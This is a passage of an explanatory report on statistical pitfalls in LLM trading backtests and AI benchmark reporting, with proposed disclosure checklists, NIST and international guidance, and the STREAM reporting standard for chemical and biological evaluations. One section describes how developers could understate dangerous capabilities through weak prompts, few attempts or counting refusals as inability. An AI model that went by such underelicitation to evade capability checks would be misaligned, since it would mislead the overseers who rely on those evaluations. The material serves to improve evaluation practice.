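Language models coded the papers and had to support each answer with a quotation, which a script then searched for in the paper. A second model-based coder recoded 18 papers and agreed with the first on 89% to 100% of them, depending on the question. But a quotation can be in the paper and still be misread, and two language models may misread it in the same way. Zhang also sells research tools in this field, so has a commercial interest in finding that current practice is poor. The failed predictions and the published data make that interest less of a concern.

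Xu and colleagues looked at fewer papers in more depth. They judged 18 papers on six subjects, for a total of 108 judgments. Twenty did not apply, mostly because some papers described market simulators or proposals without a backtest. Of the other 88, four met the full standard according to the review's text, or six according to its table, all for testing in more than one kind of market. No paper fully documented any of the other five subjects: when information became available, what the model might have remembered, how the assets were chosen, trading costs, and how the researchers picked the configuration.

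None of those 16 papers applied a multiple-testing correction, which is compatible with Zhang's 9%. If 9% of all papers applied one, a random sample of 16 would include no such paper about one time in five. Xu and colleagues chose their papers by hand to cover the main types of system and refined their criteria during the review, so their counts don't estimate rates for the whole field.

Both audits measure what papers report, not whether their results are biased. If a paper gives no trial count, its results may come from the only configuration tested, but readers can't tell.

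### What each remedy guards against

Zhang proposes that every paper on LLM trading give six lines of information:

1. The dates of the test and the number of assets.
2. The main model, its training cutoff, and whether the test came after it.
3. The trading costs assumed, and the cost at which the result would disappear.
4. The number of strategies, prompts or configurations tried.
5. A statistic corrected for that number, such as the Deflated Sharpe Ratio or the Reality Check.
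6. A comparison with a market baseline or with random choices from similar assets.

The cost in the third line is especially useful because readers can compare it with their own. If an agent's profit in the backtest disappears at a cost of 0.1% per trade, an investor paying 0.15% would have lost money.

However, the six lines don't cover how the researcher chose the assets. A researcher could complete all six after testing only companies that are large today. The protocol from Xu and colleagues requires the selection rule, its date, and either a point-in-time list, which includes companies that later left the market, or a fixed set chosen before the test period. It also calls for a dated plan, a list of departures from it, the failed runs, and a record of the information the agent had at each decision. This is much more work than six lines, and most readers would never check it all. Researchers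 could put the six lines in the paper and the full record in an online appendix.

Four remedies do most of the work against data snooping, and each leaves something open:

| Remedy | Guards against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trial log | Forgotten or uncounted trials | Trials run outside the program |
| Pre-registration | Changing the measure, baseline or stopping rule after seeing results | A plan based on earlier results from the same data |
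| Holdout used once | Luck in choosing the winner, however many trials there were | Missing failed companies, and leaks that affect the holdout too |
| Multiple-testing correction | Luck across the trials counted | Trials that nobody counted |

A log is more reliable than a researcher's memory if nobody can run a test without logging it, as in the system Gencay built. But as Xu and colleagues point out, a log can't recover exploration from before it started. A researcher could also run a whole search, dislike the result, and begin again with an empty log.

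Pre-registration, which means writing down the analysis before seeing the data, helped correct an error in Zhang's audit. The first version of the script selected the wrong papers for the prediction about training data, in a way that guaranteed a result of 100%. Because Zhang had already committed to a definition, the script could be checked against it and corrected. The published log includes the mistake.

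Some researchers say they lack the software for such checks. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* surveyed 112 researchers and practitioners, and 74% of the 50 who finished said ready-made evaluation tools were scarce or did not exist. People with strong complaints may have been more likely to finish. Logging and corrections take little effort once someone has written the program, so shared software would remove much of this obstacle. A holdout will always be a greater burden, because it uses up data.

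### A list for AI evaluation reports

Most of these remedies carry over to AI benchmarks. A developer that announces a benchmark score could disclose seven things:

1. How many model versions, prompts and settings could have supplied the published score, and how the developer picked the winner.
2. Which runs and items it left out, why, and what the score would be if each counted as a failure.
3. The result on every item, for every candidate and for the comparison model.
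4. The margin of error of the lead, and how many times each model took the test.
5. The result after a correction for the number of candidates, next to the uncorrected one.
6. Which test items the developer or the training data had access to.
7. The result of a final test on new items, which only the chosen model and the comparison model took, once.

The third entry matters most, because readers can use it to calculate the margin of error and run the Reality Check themselves.

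Item-level results also show whether a model fails predictably. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study that ran each of 14 models five times on every task. An agent that solves 70% of tasks might fail the same 30% every time, or a different 30% in each run. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

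A report can publish each model's result on each item without publishing the questions. A table of ones and zeros with numbered items is enough to compare two models. If the test is private, however, developers can see from the table which items their models failed, which makes it easier to tune the next version to the test. The test's owner could delay publishing the table until it retires the items, or give the table only to an independent auditor.

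An auditor could also deal with most objections about trade secrets. A description of each variant might reveal a good deal about how a developer builds its models. The auditor could inspect the full log and publish only the number of variants, which reveals little, along with the selection rule and the corrected result. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues suggest something similar for public leaderboards, where the organiser already has every entry's results. They want leaderboards to keep the original scores visible and show the correction for luck and a range of plausible ranks next to the raw ranking.

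Logs of AI tests can be incomplete for the same reasons as logs of backtests. One solution is for the test's owner to run the models, because it then sees every attempt on its items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a programme in July 2026, initially for models that work with images and text. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, developers' models have no access to the test data in advance. The owner still won't know about variants the developer rejected after using a similar private test, but that doesn't bias the final score as long as the private test shares no items with the official one.

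If the number of variants tried is still uncertain, the report can state how many unreported variants would make the lead no longer significant. Readers could use that number much like Zhang's figure for the cost at which a profit disappears.

### The list applied to an invented claim

Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 80% on a benchmark of 400 office tasks, against 74% for a rival. The full disclosure might look like this:

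| Item | What the company discloses |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 12 variants (four versions of the model with three prompts each). The company picked the one with the highest score on this benchmark. |
| Runs and items left out | The winner crashed on ten tasks, and the 80% leaves them out. Counting them as failures, it solved 312 of 400, or 78%. The rival's 74% covers all 400. |
| Item-level results | Attached for all 12 variants and the rival. The winner alone solved 36 tasks, and the rival alone solved 20. |
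| Uncertainty | The lead is 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 7.6. Each variant took the test once. |
| Adjusted result | The p-value is 0.016 before correction and 0.065 with the Reality Check. |
| Exposure to test data | The tasks have been public for a year, and six appeared in the training data. Without those six, the lead is 3.8 points. |
| Fresh final test | On 500 new tasks, the lead is 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 6.9 and a p-value of 0.017. |

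The company still leads, but by 3.6 points instead of 6. Leaving out the crashes had inflated the lead by 2 points, which a correction for the number of variants would not have revealed.

The p-value of 0.065 assumes that any two variants' leads have a correlation of about 0.8. A reader who knew only the number of variants would have to use the Bonferroni correction, which gives about 0.20. Publishing the item-level results therefore helps the company.

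Even so, neither corrected p-value passes a 5% test, so a strict reader would have dismissed a model that really was better, which is a fair objection to relying on corrections alone. On 400 tasks like these, a variant with a true lead of 4 points has about a 69% chance of passing an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, but only about a 31% chance after a Bonferroni correction for 12 variants. When a gain fails the corrected test, the benchmark was too small to separate skill from luck after that much searching, and the report should state this instead of calling the gain false.

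The fresh test avoids the penalty because the company picked the winner before running it. It needs 1,000 answers from two models, in addition to the 4,800 the 12 variants produced during the search. Writing 500 new tasks would probably cost far more than running them. A company that can't afford new tasks could set aside part of the original benchmark before the search begins, but the results on each part would be noisier because it would have fewer tasks.

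### What the official guidance asks for

The closest thing to an official standard for benchmark reports is a NIST draft, AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. International guidance from July 2026 still linked to the initial draft.

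According to Princeton University's comment, the draft's reporting section asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, to consider publishing item-level results along with averages, and to qualify their claims. The draft treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers support all this but want more attention to how consistently a model performs. They advise against presenting a single run as proof that a model can do something reliably.

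The July guidance is International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, and it wrote the guidance for outside organisations that test other companies' models. It deals with data snooping more directly than most guidance does. Evaluators should keep a record of the settings they tried and discarded, and should divide the test items into three separate sets before adjusting anything:

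- two to five items for looking at how the model behaves,
- 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings,
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning.

The network calls tuning on the items used for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of testing. However, its suggested proportions would leave only 100 to 150 items of a 500-item benchmark for the final score. For a model that solves 80% of the items, this raises the standard error from 1.8 percentage points to between 3.3 and 4.0. The network acknowledges that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with thousands of items can keep a much larger share for the final score. An evaluator with only a few hundred may do better to tune on a different benchmark of the same kind.

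Under the guidance, evaluators should also label each log as a debugging, development or final run, and record the exact model version, provider and code version. An auditor could then count the attempts. But the guidance treats the interpretation of results as out of scope and doesn't explain how to correct a score for the number of settings tried.

Other work focuses on the margin of error. Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends reporting standard errors, allowing for related items, and comparing two models item by item. A second NIST document, AI 800-3, applies more elaborate statistical methods to 22 language models on three benchmarks, and NIST reports that these methods often measure uncertainty more precisely than current ones. In the invented example, however, the interval from 0.4 to 7.6 excluded zero but did not account for the other 11 variants.

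ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, also asks evaluators to state what the evaluation is for and which uses it should inform. The purpose affects how much else they need to disclose. A claim that one model beats another needs a correction for the number of variants tested. For a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous, the main question is how hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

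### When a low score favours the developer

Developers also test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A high score on such a test can delay a release or require expensive safeguards, so developers have an incentive to get a low score, unlike on an ordinary benchmark. They could do so by using a poor prompt, giving the model no tools, stopping after a few attempts, or counting refusals as inability. A selective report would then contain the model's weakest attempts instead of its strongest.

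Correcting for multiple tests makes false alarms rarer but real dangers easier to miss. This happens, for example, if a developer runs ten dangerous-capability tests and raises the alarm only when a result is significantly above a safe level after a Bonferroni correction. A small test can also miss a danger. If a model fails all 20 tasks it attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). To support a claim of safety, the upper end of the interval should be below the danger level. A "not significant" result isn't enough.

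The best of many attempts can also be the right figure to report. If a model gives a correct and dangerous answer in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one such answer. Reporting only the 2% average would obscure this risk.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Under this standard, developers should report the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, describe the prompts, tools, time limits and active safeguards, and say whether they tried other testing conditions. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum scores to be the most informative results in most cases. They also suggest that routinely reporting alternative conditions could discourage developers from picking whichever one suits them.

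They illustrate the standard with an invented model:

| Who took the test, and how | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model, standard conditions | 47.3% | 42.1% to 52.5% |
| Model, with extra supporting software | 52.6% | 47.9% to 57.3% |
| Model, with extra software, higher limits and the best of five answers | 63.7% | 58.9% to 68.5% |
| Human experts | 62% | 51.7% to 72.3% |

A developer that reported only the first row could say its model was well below expert level, although the same model matched the experts in the third row. Readers therefore need to know which conditions the developer tried and how much effort went into them.

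A maximum can mislead too. In the third row, the testers used the answer key to pick the best of five answers. An attacker has no answer key, so the 63.7% is realistic only if the attacker can recognise a good answer, for instance by testing it. Luck can also inflate the maximum. A model that guesses at random on 100 questions with four choices each will average 25%, but its best score in 100 runs will be about 36%. A report should therefore give the number of attempts and explain how the attacker would know which one had worked. Testers who tune prompts should still do so on separate items, as the International Network advises, or they may mistake a prompt's lucky score for a dangerous ability.

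Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. Newer models have long since replaced all three. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, but each report did much worse on its own. On their best-documented tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report five of 19.

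None of the three gave full details of how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or said what result would have proved their safety conclusion wrong. Without these two disclosures, readers can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the abilities or because the testers did too little to draw them out.

The choice of test format can matter as much as effort. OpenAI tested o3 on troubleshooting virology experiments, using questions with one correct choice, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. This suggested no progress in a sensitive skill. SecureBio, which created the test, later used a harder format in which a model must identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published this format, which it recommends, after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not using it.

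The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, the model outscored experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison is rough because the experts took the harder version of the virology test, but it makes the results look much more serious.

Reed and two colleagues made the comparison, and all three also helped write the standard. The developers published their reports before the standard existed. Those reports were among the most detailed at the time, so typical industry practice was probably worse. Reed and colleagues sent their judgments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

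Safety evaluations have a stronger case for secrecy than ordinary benchmarks, because a detailed account of how testers got dangerous answers could help an attacker. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, proposes three levels of disclosure. The public would see the main findings, the study's limitations and the results on public benchmarks. Only trusted networks would receive detailed methods, and specific weaknesses in a model would stay private.

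McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body in the report. The public would still not see the details needed to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. The statement would therefore be most useful if it said how many approaches the testers tried, whether the published score came from the strongest one, and whether the reviewers had seen the logs of the others.
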